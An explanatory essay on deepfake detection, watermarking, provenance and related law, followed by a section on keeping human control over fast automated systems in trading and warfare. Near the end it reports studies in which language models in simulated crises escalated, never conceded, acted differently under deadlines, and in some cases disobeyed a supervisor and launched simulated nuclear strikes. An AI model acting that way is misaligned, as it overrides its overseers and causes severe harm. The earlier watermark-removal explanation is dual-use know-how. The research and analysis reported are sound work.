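Combining people with software helps only if the software is usually right. Matthew Groh and colleagues (2022) showed videos to 15,016 people and let them see a detector's result. People and software together beat either alone, but when the software was wrong, many people abandoned a correct answer.

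Even a very accurate detector runs into a problem of arithmetic when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of fakes and 95% of real files, and that one file in 1,000 is fake. Among 100,000 files there are 100 fakes and 99,900 real files. The detector catches 95 of the fakes, and it also raises an alarm over 5% of the real files, which is 4,995. Of its 5,090 alarms, only 95 are right, or about 2%. In general, if *b* is the share of files that are fake, *s* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *c* the share of real files that it correctly clears:

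*share of alarms that are right = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))*

The same detector is right in 68% of its alarms if one file in ten is fake, and in 95% if half are. This makes it useful to an investigator who already has reason to suspect a file. But if one file in 1,000 on a social media platform is fake, deleting every file the detector flags would remove about 50 real files for every fake. For half its alarms to be right at that rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 real files by mistake. If a second detector also had to flag a file, and the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, about 27% of their joint alarms would be right. In practice, a blurry or heavily compressed file may confuse both, which would lower that share.

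These numbers matter less when a false alarm does little harm. A bank can use a weak detector to decide which callers get an extra identity question, because honest callers flagged by mistake lose only a minute.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI tool puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. In an image, the tool changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In text, it influences the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, describes a simple method. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then nudges the model towards green words. Someone who has the key can count them later. If a text has *T* words, of which *G* are green, the strength of the evidence is:

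*z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)*

Unmarked text should be about half green, which gives a *z* near zero. If 140 words out of 200 are green, *z* is about 5.7, and the chance of unmarked text having that many is below one in ten million. If 14 words out of 20 are green, the share is the same but *z* is only 1.8, and unmarked text would have at least that many green words about 6% of the time. Short messages are therefore hard to mark reliably, and so is any text in which the model has little choice of words, such as a line of computer code or a quotation.

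A watermark can survive some editing but not a determined effort to remove it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, proves this under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to tell whether an altered file is still good enough to use, and to make many small random changes that usually leave it usable. Enough of these changes will erase any watermark. Watermarks are still useful, because most people who forward a fake don't try to remove the mark. But a fraudster has good reason to try, or to choose an open-weight model that never adds one.

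A watermark can also mislead people about a real photograph. Someone who wants to discredit the photograph could brighten it slightly with an AI editor that adds a watermark, then circulate the result. A detector would correctly report that AI had altered the photograph, and many viewers would conclude that the event never happened.

### Signed provenance records

A provenance record travels with a file and lists where the file came from and what people have done to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes the main standard. When a photographer takes a picture, the camera records details such as the time and the device. It calculates a short code, called a hash, that would change if anyone altered the picture. It signs the details and the hash with a secret key stored in the camera. A viewer's software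 recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If the photographer crops the picture, editing software can add that step and sign the new version.

Checking a photo's signature can be very reliable, but it proves little about the scene, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. The signature's reliability also depends on the camera. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

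More often, the record is lost, because a screenshot doesn't carry it over and many websites delete it when someone uploads a file. One remedy is to add a watermark that points to a stored copy of the record, so that viewers can still recover it. AI companies can use watermarks to label what their tools make, while news agencies and courts benefit more from records that help show a picture is genuine.

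### Checks that ignore appearance

When someone requests a payment by voice or video, the safest course is to assume that the voice or face could be fake. The person who receives the request ends the call, looks up the requester's number in the company's own records and rings it. A number from the message or the caller is unsafe because a criminal would supply one that an accomplice answers. For a large sum, a second employee then has to approve the payment separately.

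Either step could have stopped the Arup fraud, provided the second approver had not been on the same video call. A second approver who has watched the same fake adds little protection. The second approver should start from the original invoice or contract and make their own call.

A question can also test a caller's identity. In 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, asking for help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A question is a weaker check than a call-back because a criminal who has read the company's email might know the answer.

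Call-backs fail when a criminal has taken over the manager's phone number or changed the number on file. They also fail when staff feel unable to question a senior manager who says the matter is urgent. A company can reduce the second problem by making the check compulsory for everyone's requests, including the chief executive's, so that nobody has to decide whether to doubt the boss. The criminal then has to get past the phone network or tamper with the company's records as well as produce a good fake, and better AI-generated video doesn't help with the network or the records. Ordinary care removes most of the danger, so impersonating a manager to steal from a company is not an inherently risky capability.

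Households are less well protected. A family can agree on a code word, but few will remember it when a caller who sounds like their daughter says she has been arrested. Banks can help by delaying unusual payments. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into authorising a transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. That gives both banks a reason to stop a suspicious payment, even if the customer insists that the caller is genuine.

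### When the audience is the public

Voters can't ask a president directly whether a recording is real, so they depend on journalists, campaigns and officials to check it. A correction may reach fewer people than the fake did. Provenance records help journalists more than they help voters directly, because newsrooms have the time and software to examine them.

A fake may also do damage without fooling anyone. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Those who saw a deceptive version were more likely to be unsure whether it was real than to believe it, and this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found in two experiments that warning people about deepfakes also made them doubt real political videos, without making them better at recognising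 fake ones.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can benefit from this doubt. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician urged supporters to rally against dishonest opponents. Both versions won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They had little effect when participants had seen a video.

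The difference between text and video is the most important finding and the one most likely to be out of date. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video. If participants believed the videos because they thought video was hard to fake, the same denial might work today. If they believed them because watching someone speak is more persuasive than reading about it, the result could still hold. Repeating the video experiments with people who regularly see AI-generated clips would help separate these explanations. The experiments also measured opinions right after a single denial, whereas a real scandal continues for weeks as reporters find other witnesses.

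Signed records make true recordings harder to dismiss, but if viewers come to expect a signature, a bystander's unsigned phone video of police violence becomes easier to reject. The bystander may have good reasons not to attach identifying details. Courts have older ways to check unsigned recordings, such as questioning the person who made the recording and comparing it with footage from other cameras.

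### Sexual images that everyone knows are fake

Verifying a request can prevent a fraudulent bank transfer because the harm happens only after somebody believes the request. With a sexual deepfake, the harm begins when someone makes the image and grows as other people see it. A schoolgirl whose classmates pass around a fake nude gains little from proof that it is fake, since they may know that already. It still humiliates her, and she can't tell who has kept a copy. An "AI-generated" label might protect her from a false accusation, but it doesn't restore her control over how her body is depicted. The useful controls act on the tools that make the images, the platforms that spread them, and the people who make or share them.

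The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, bans knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic. The ban took effect immediately, as the privacy association IAPP explains. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove a reported image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty (FTC, 2026). The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that the duty applies to most websites, apps and services that host users' content, and that each violation can cost $53,088.

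Enforcement has begun but is still at an early stage. In May 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites and told platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance. It suggested, for example, that they number each request so that victims can track it (FTC, 2026). Victims can complain to the agency if a platform has not acted after 48 hours, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that the first person sentenced under the Act received 15 years in prison in September. His crimes involved real and AI-generated images and included threats of violence to numerous victims. The sentence reflects much more than one fake picture, since the Act's maximum for publishing an intimate image is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim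 is a child.

The Act has two obvious gaps. It punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish it, but not making one and keeping it. And because platforms only have to look for identical copies, a victim may have to report the image again after someone crops it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the Act has no penalty for false removal requests. A platform that has 48 hours to decide, and faces a large fine for keeping an illegal image, may delete lawful pictures without checking. This objection is serious for journalism and satire, though a platform can restore a wrongly deleted picture, while a victim can't recall an image that thousands of people have saved.

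The EU has gone further and acted against the tools themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban "nudification". The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council introduced it in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar one at the same time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

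Despite the ban, the regulation expressly allows developers to build systems that are technically able to produce such images. A company may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make them. A general image generator is also illegal if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. Safeguards might include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, and filtering its output. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. The ban does not cover cartoons, nor does it cover medical images and virtual fitting rooms that either show no intimate parts or have the person's consent.

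This is a sensible place to draw the line, because an ordinary photo editor and a nudification app may rely on much the same model. But regulators still have to decide much of what "reasonable" means, since no filter stops every request and the regulation requires only that safeguards match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of abuse.

The rule on users applies only to "deployers", a term that in the AI Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore subject to national criminal law rather than the AI Act, which still covers the app's maker. A separate EU directive requires every member state except Denmark to criminalise sharing such fakes by June 2027.

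Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Enforcement depends partly on national authorities. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Brussels Times reports that Belgium's draft law was waiting for a parliamentary vote that had no date.

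### Marking and labelling under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's general rules on fakes, in Article 50, require disclosure but do not restrict what people may make. The regulation that banned nudification also gave companies four extra months to mark the output of older systems.

| Duty under Article 50 | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
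| Add machine-readable marks to AI-generated audio, images, video and text, for systems first marketed on or after 2 August 2026 | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Add the same marks, for systems already on the market before that date | Provider | 2 December 2026 |
| Visibly label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The EU's AI Act defines a provider as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. A provider that fails to mark its system's output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act defines a deepfake broadly, as an image, recording or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear to be authentic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, the labelling duty applied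 even if nobody meant to deceive. An advertiser who made a realistic video of a celebrity with the celebrity's permission would still need to label it. The European Commission adopted the final version in July as *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

Six independent experts drafted a voluntary code on how to comply, with input from more than 180 organisations and individuals, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the code asks providers for several layers of marking instead of one. This makes sense because a watermark may survive a screenshot that removes a signed record. The European Commission accepts following the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that use other methods have to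 show national authorities that these work.

By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that accepted the section for providers. xAI, which develops Grok and was behind the year's largest nudification scandal, was not on the list. Staying out is legal, but xAI has not made the same public commitment as its main competitors.

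Some companies have announced changes that go beyond signing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, Anthropic began marking the output of its Claude models worldwide in August. In October, OpenAI announced a watermark for text and code, but only for output generated in the EU, according to Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Google already had SynthID, a watermark for images, audio and text. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and OpenAI among Google's partners on the technology. A shared watermark is more useful than a separate one for each company because a single check can cover the output of many tools.

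These announcements are good evidence that the law has changed what large developers do, but much weaker evidence that Europeans can now recognise fakes. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, complains of "Machine-Only Transparency", in which a company fully meets its duty while a person who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The visible labels are meant for that person, but they depend on whoever publishes the fake to add them, which a swindler will not do.

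Social media platforms could fill this gap by reading the marks and showing viewers a notice. In October 2025, before the EU's duties applied, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed provenance record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description they had to open. Article 50 places its duties on providers and deployers of AI systems, so a platform that only hosts other people's videos can still ignore the marks.

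## Keeping the power to stop fast automated decisions

Staff can call a manager back to confirm a payment because the payment can wait a few minutes. Trading software can send thousands of orders in that time, and the crew of a missile-defence battery may have about a minute to decide whether to fire. Speed is a risk of its own in such systems because a mistake can repeat many times before anybody steps in, even if each automated decision is as good as a person's would have been.

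### How losses grow

Suppose a faulty system loses money at a steady rate, *r*. The total loss is then:

*r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)*

Faster software raises *r*, but the three times do not shrink to match because they depend mostly on people. More reliable software can even lengthen the first, since people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails.

Fast systems can also amplify one another. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used software to price a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the second program then set its own at about 1.27 times the first, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. By the time the biologist Michael Eisen worked out what was happening, one copy was on sale for more than $23 million. Neither program malfunctioned, and each rule would have been harmless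 against a human competitor.

If each round of responses multiplies an effect by *k*, the effect after *n* rounds is *k^n* times its original size. It dies away if *k* is below one and grows without limit if *k* is above one. At 27% a round, a $50 book takes about 55 rounds to reach $23 million. Somebody has almost two months to notice if the price updates once a day, but less than a minute if it updates once a second. The faster case is an extreme form of Perrow's tight coupling.

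### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a botched software installation nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. This account follows the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

A technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order switched it on. The program was supposed to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that made it stop, and nobody had tested it since. When the market opened, the program kept trading on 212 orders it had already filled, and in 45 minutes it made about four million trades in 154 stocks.

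Knight's staff soon saw a large position building up in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool gave no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program on those servers too. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody had acted on them.

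The next day, Knight Capital (2012) put the loss at about $440 million. In *The New York Times*, Popper (2012) described this as $10 million a minute, close to the average of $9.8 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that average rate, stopping after five minutes would have cut the loss to about $49 million, and stopping after one minute to about $10 million. The real rate varied, and the final loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it sold the unwanted shares. Knight Capital later reported a loss of $461.1 million, including related costs.

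An automatic limit could have acted much sooner than any person. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, an average of $148 million a minute. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. At the average rate, the positions would have passed the limit in less than a second.

An SEC rule that took effect in 2011 already required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. The loss therefore came from neglecting ordinary precautions, and it doesn't show that fast trading is inherently risky. It shows that a company can have a compliance process and still miss the danger. Knight's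 reviewers had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't asked what would happen if the software that sent the orders malfunctioned.

### What markets changed after the flash crash

In November 2010, the SEC adopted the rule that Knight later broke. It had proposed the rule before the "flash crash" that May, which showed how quickly automated trading could go wrong. On the afternoon of 6 May, US share prices had already fallen by more than 4% when they dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. A joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, found that one firm had used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program set its selling rate at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them back and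 forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return, and prices steadied and began to recover. Elsewhere, some shares had traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. People still dispute how much the selling program was to blame, and a British trader later admitted placing fake orders in the same market that day.

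US regulators and exchanges then added new controls and tightened old ones.

| Control | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | A broker's software rejects an order that is too large, looks like a duplicate or would take the firm past its financial limits | The broker has to set sensible limits and connect them to every route into the market |
| Kill switch | A broker or exchange cancels all of a firm's open orders and blocks new ones | Someone has to decide when to use it, and the firm still holds whatever it has already bought |
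| Price band | Exchanges refuse trades too far from a stock's average price over the past five minutes, usually 5% for large companies. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes | Many pauses at once make related investments hard to price |
| Market-wide halt | If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% in a day, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes, except near the close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day | Traders may rush to sell before the halt |

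These controls overlap, so one can limit the damage when another fails. In 2012 Knight's pre-trade limits failed, but an early version of the stock-by-stock pauses was already in place. According to the law firm CMS (2012), the head of the SEC said those pauses helped limit the effect on everyone else. The New York Stock Exchange also cancelled that morning's trades in six stocks, as The Trade reported. An exchange can cancel trades because it has a record of every trade and authority over both parties.

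Pauses can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, price bands led to 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while many of its stocks were not trading. Several funds sold for far less than the stocks they held were worth.

### Halts that worked and halts that failed

The market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. On 16 March, it stopped within seconds of the opening. The index never reached the 13% threshold, although it closed down more than 7% on three of the four days.

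A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, had calmed the market and had not caused a significant rush to sell before they took effect. The SEC made the arrangement permanent the next year. The working group was partly judging its own members' system. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so the evidence that they worked smoothly is stronger than the evidence that they prevented a larger crash.

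China had a very different experience. On 4 January 2016, it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell by 5%, and ended trading for the day if the index fell by 7%. The market reached both limits that afternoon. On 7 January, prices fell by 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. After the pause, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said the rule had done more harm than good.

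The main suspected cause was what economists call the magnet effect. Someone who fears being unable to sell after a 5% fall has a reason to sell at 4%, which brings the halt closer. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. But China's currency was also weakening that week, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire, so prices might have fallen sharply anyway.

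Research on the magnet effect has produced mixed results. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits in Taiwan and found that prices clearly accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but only weakly as they approached the lower one. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found signs of hurried trading before the New York Stock Exchange closed early in October 1997. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, shows mathematically how a halt can make prices more volatile near the threshold, which makes reaching it more likely. Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found that American pauses in single stocks broke runs of falling or rising prices and helped traders find a fair price, but that volatility was higher afterwards.

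### Approval, supervision and review

"Human control" of a fast automated system can mean several things. With human approval, the system recommends an action but can't take it until a person agrees. With human supervision, it acts on its own but a person can stop it. With after-the-fact review, people examine what it did and correct the system or punish whoever was responsible. Military writers often call the first two "in the loop" and "on the loop".

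Approval is safest if the action can wait and the person has time to judge it. Supervision works only if people can notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the system before the harm is done. Knight's staff were supervising their trading software, but they took 45 minutes to stop it and the harm took only a few. Review comes too late to protect the first victim, so it is reasonable when each mistake is small and reversible. A bank might use review alone for blocked card payments, since it can apologise and unblock the card.

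Approval can also become a formality. If a commander receives 200 proposed targets in an hour, they have 18 seconds for each one. In that time they can do little more than check that the software has filled in the form, though they may believe that a person is making every decision.

### Whether people overrule the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The software had misclassified the jet as a missile aimed at radar sites, and a device that should have identified the jet as friendly had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the software's classification.

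Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants briefly saw pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, after which they could change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

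Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants also relied on advice more when the task was hard or when the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust a system more than they should, while thorough training would help.

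The participants were members of the public looking at pictures on a screen. Officers have more training, but they also face fatigue, fear and the possible deaths of colleagues, and the experiment cannot show how these differences would balance out. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that adding a person automatically adds independent judgement.

### When delay can lose a war

In a war, one side can keep moving while the other stops to think, and no third party has the power to halt both. Stock markets have largely avoided this problem because an exchange halts buyers and sellers together, so nobody gains by refusing to pause.

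How serious this is depends on what each side wants most. If each government would most like to attack while the other hesitates, a promise to pause is hard to trust, because each would gain by breaking it. If both would rather avoid an attack and would act only because they fear the other will, better information can be enough to prevent one. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line. A hotline lets one side explain an accident before the other responds, though it can't stop either from attacking.

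An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president who wants to launch land-based missiles before an attack destroys them may have less than ten minutes to decide. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The system had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches, and a fully automatic response would have given him no chance to question the warning.

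AI may reduce the time for such doubts even if it never controls a launch. Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), warns that commanders could receive a computer-written menu of responses that leaves out more creative solutions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, warns that if AI speeds up a crisis so much that leaders need AI to keep up, it becomes unclear how much control they really have. The group wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular independent reviews of how its systems could fail.

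### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a crisis. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five models negotiated, traded and attacked one another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. In a later study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched a simulated nuclear strike.

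The most detailed experiment of this kind so far simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

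At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, however badly they were losing. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines changed the behaviour of one model, GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. A developer who had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it almost too cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the experiment cannot completely separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

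The games also included accidents. Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step and an accident escalated it to all-out war, while Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third. If the chance of an accident is 10% a move, the chance of at least one in ten moves is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Leaders who exchange ten moves over two weeks can explain an accident to each other, but automated systems that exchange ten in a minute probably can't.

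The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models also read descriptions of their opponents that stressed recklessness or a need to look strong. No people played the same games, so Payne's results cannot show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons under these rules. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with more than 200 national security experts in an imagined conflict between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

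All of Payne's games were in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out. That might matter because models' value judgements can differ between languages, and Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is strongly shaped by Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The three models are also well behind today's best. Payne's experiment is most useful as a warning about testing. A model that shows restraint when it has plenty of time may not show it under the deadlines of a real crisis.

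### The case for automation

People also make disastrous decisions under pressure. In July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them to attack, but the ship's computer system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. A crew that trusted the machine more might not have fired.

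Some automated decisions are valuable because people could not make them fast enough. Many US F-16 fighters have software that takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved more than ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness. It does only one thing, in a situation where almost any alternative is worse, and it returns control as soon as the danger has passed.

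Using machines instead of crews can also give leaders a reason not to retaliate. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a planned strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) found that national security professionals in wargames responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. But governments may also be tempted to take more risks when they have less to lose.

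By contrast, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND Corporation wargame in which players used autonomous systems in an imagined conflict in East Asia. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game shows how such escalation could happen but not how likely it is.

These examples suggest using automation to give people more time, for instance by sorting sensor data or checking whether an aircraft is climbing. A warning system that spots an attack five minutes earlier gives a president five more minutes to decide. The benefit disappears if the armed forces use those minutes to launch sooner, and an opponent cannot tell from outside whether they will.

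### The rules in December 2026

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the United States and China had said so together. Their political statement provides for no inspections, doesn't define control, and doesn't cover the warning systems and advice a president would rely on. A US law passed the following month states that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires human action. Perry World House notes that governments disavow the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitments to renounce it.

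US policy does not require human approval for every use of conventional weapons. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks while an operator supervises. The exemption makes sense for a ship with seconds to stop a missile, but it is a poor model for a weapon that spends hours searching a wide area for targets.

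Countries have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In November 2026 a group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the treaty's review conference to start negotiating binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

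The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. On 21 November, the members agreed only that a group of experts would "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

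The two extra years may matter less than the pace of AI research suggests. Perry World House argues that armed forces take years to work new technology into their training and routines, so an agreement could still come in time to influence how they use it. But activists say drones that can choose and strike targets by themselves have already appeared in a few conflicts, and weapons are harder to give up once soldiers depend on them.

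Even with binding rules, compliance would be hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for checking whether a weapon is under human control. A software change could let a drone that had needed approval for each strike attack without it, and an inspector would be unlikely to see the change.

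### Where a pause can work

A fast system is much easier to govern if somebody has authority over all the parties, if stopping leaves everyone reasonably safe, and if no one gains by carrying on while the others wait. The table applies these conditions to five activities. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Activity | Who can stop everyone? | Is it safe to stop? | Does refusing to pause pay? |
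|---|---|---|---|
| Trading shares on an exchange | The exchange or its regulator | Usually, for minutes or hours | No, because nobody can trade |
| AI agents working inside one company | The company | Usually, if it can resume or undo the work | Rarely |
| Defending a network during a cyber attack | Nobody | Often not | Yes, for the attacker |
| Shooting down incoming missiles | Nobody | No | Yes, for the attacker |
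| Launching nuclear weapons | Nobody | Yes, if enough weapons would survive an attack | Less, if both sides' weapons would survive |

Companies that deploy AI agents are in much the same position as an exchange and can borrow its methods. They can cap how much an agent may spend or delete in an hour, have software enforce the cap, and decide beforehand who can shut the agent down. They should also practise a shutdown, since Knight's engineers made their worst mistake while attempting a fix they had never rehearsed.

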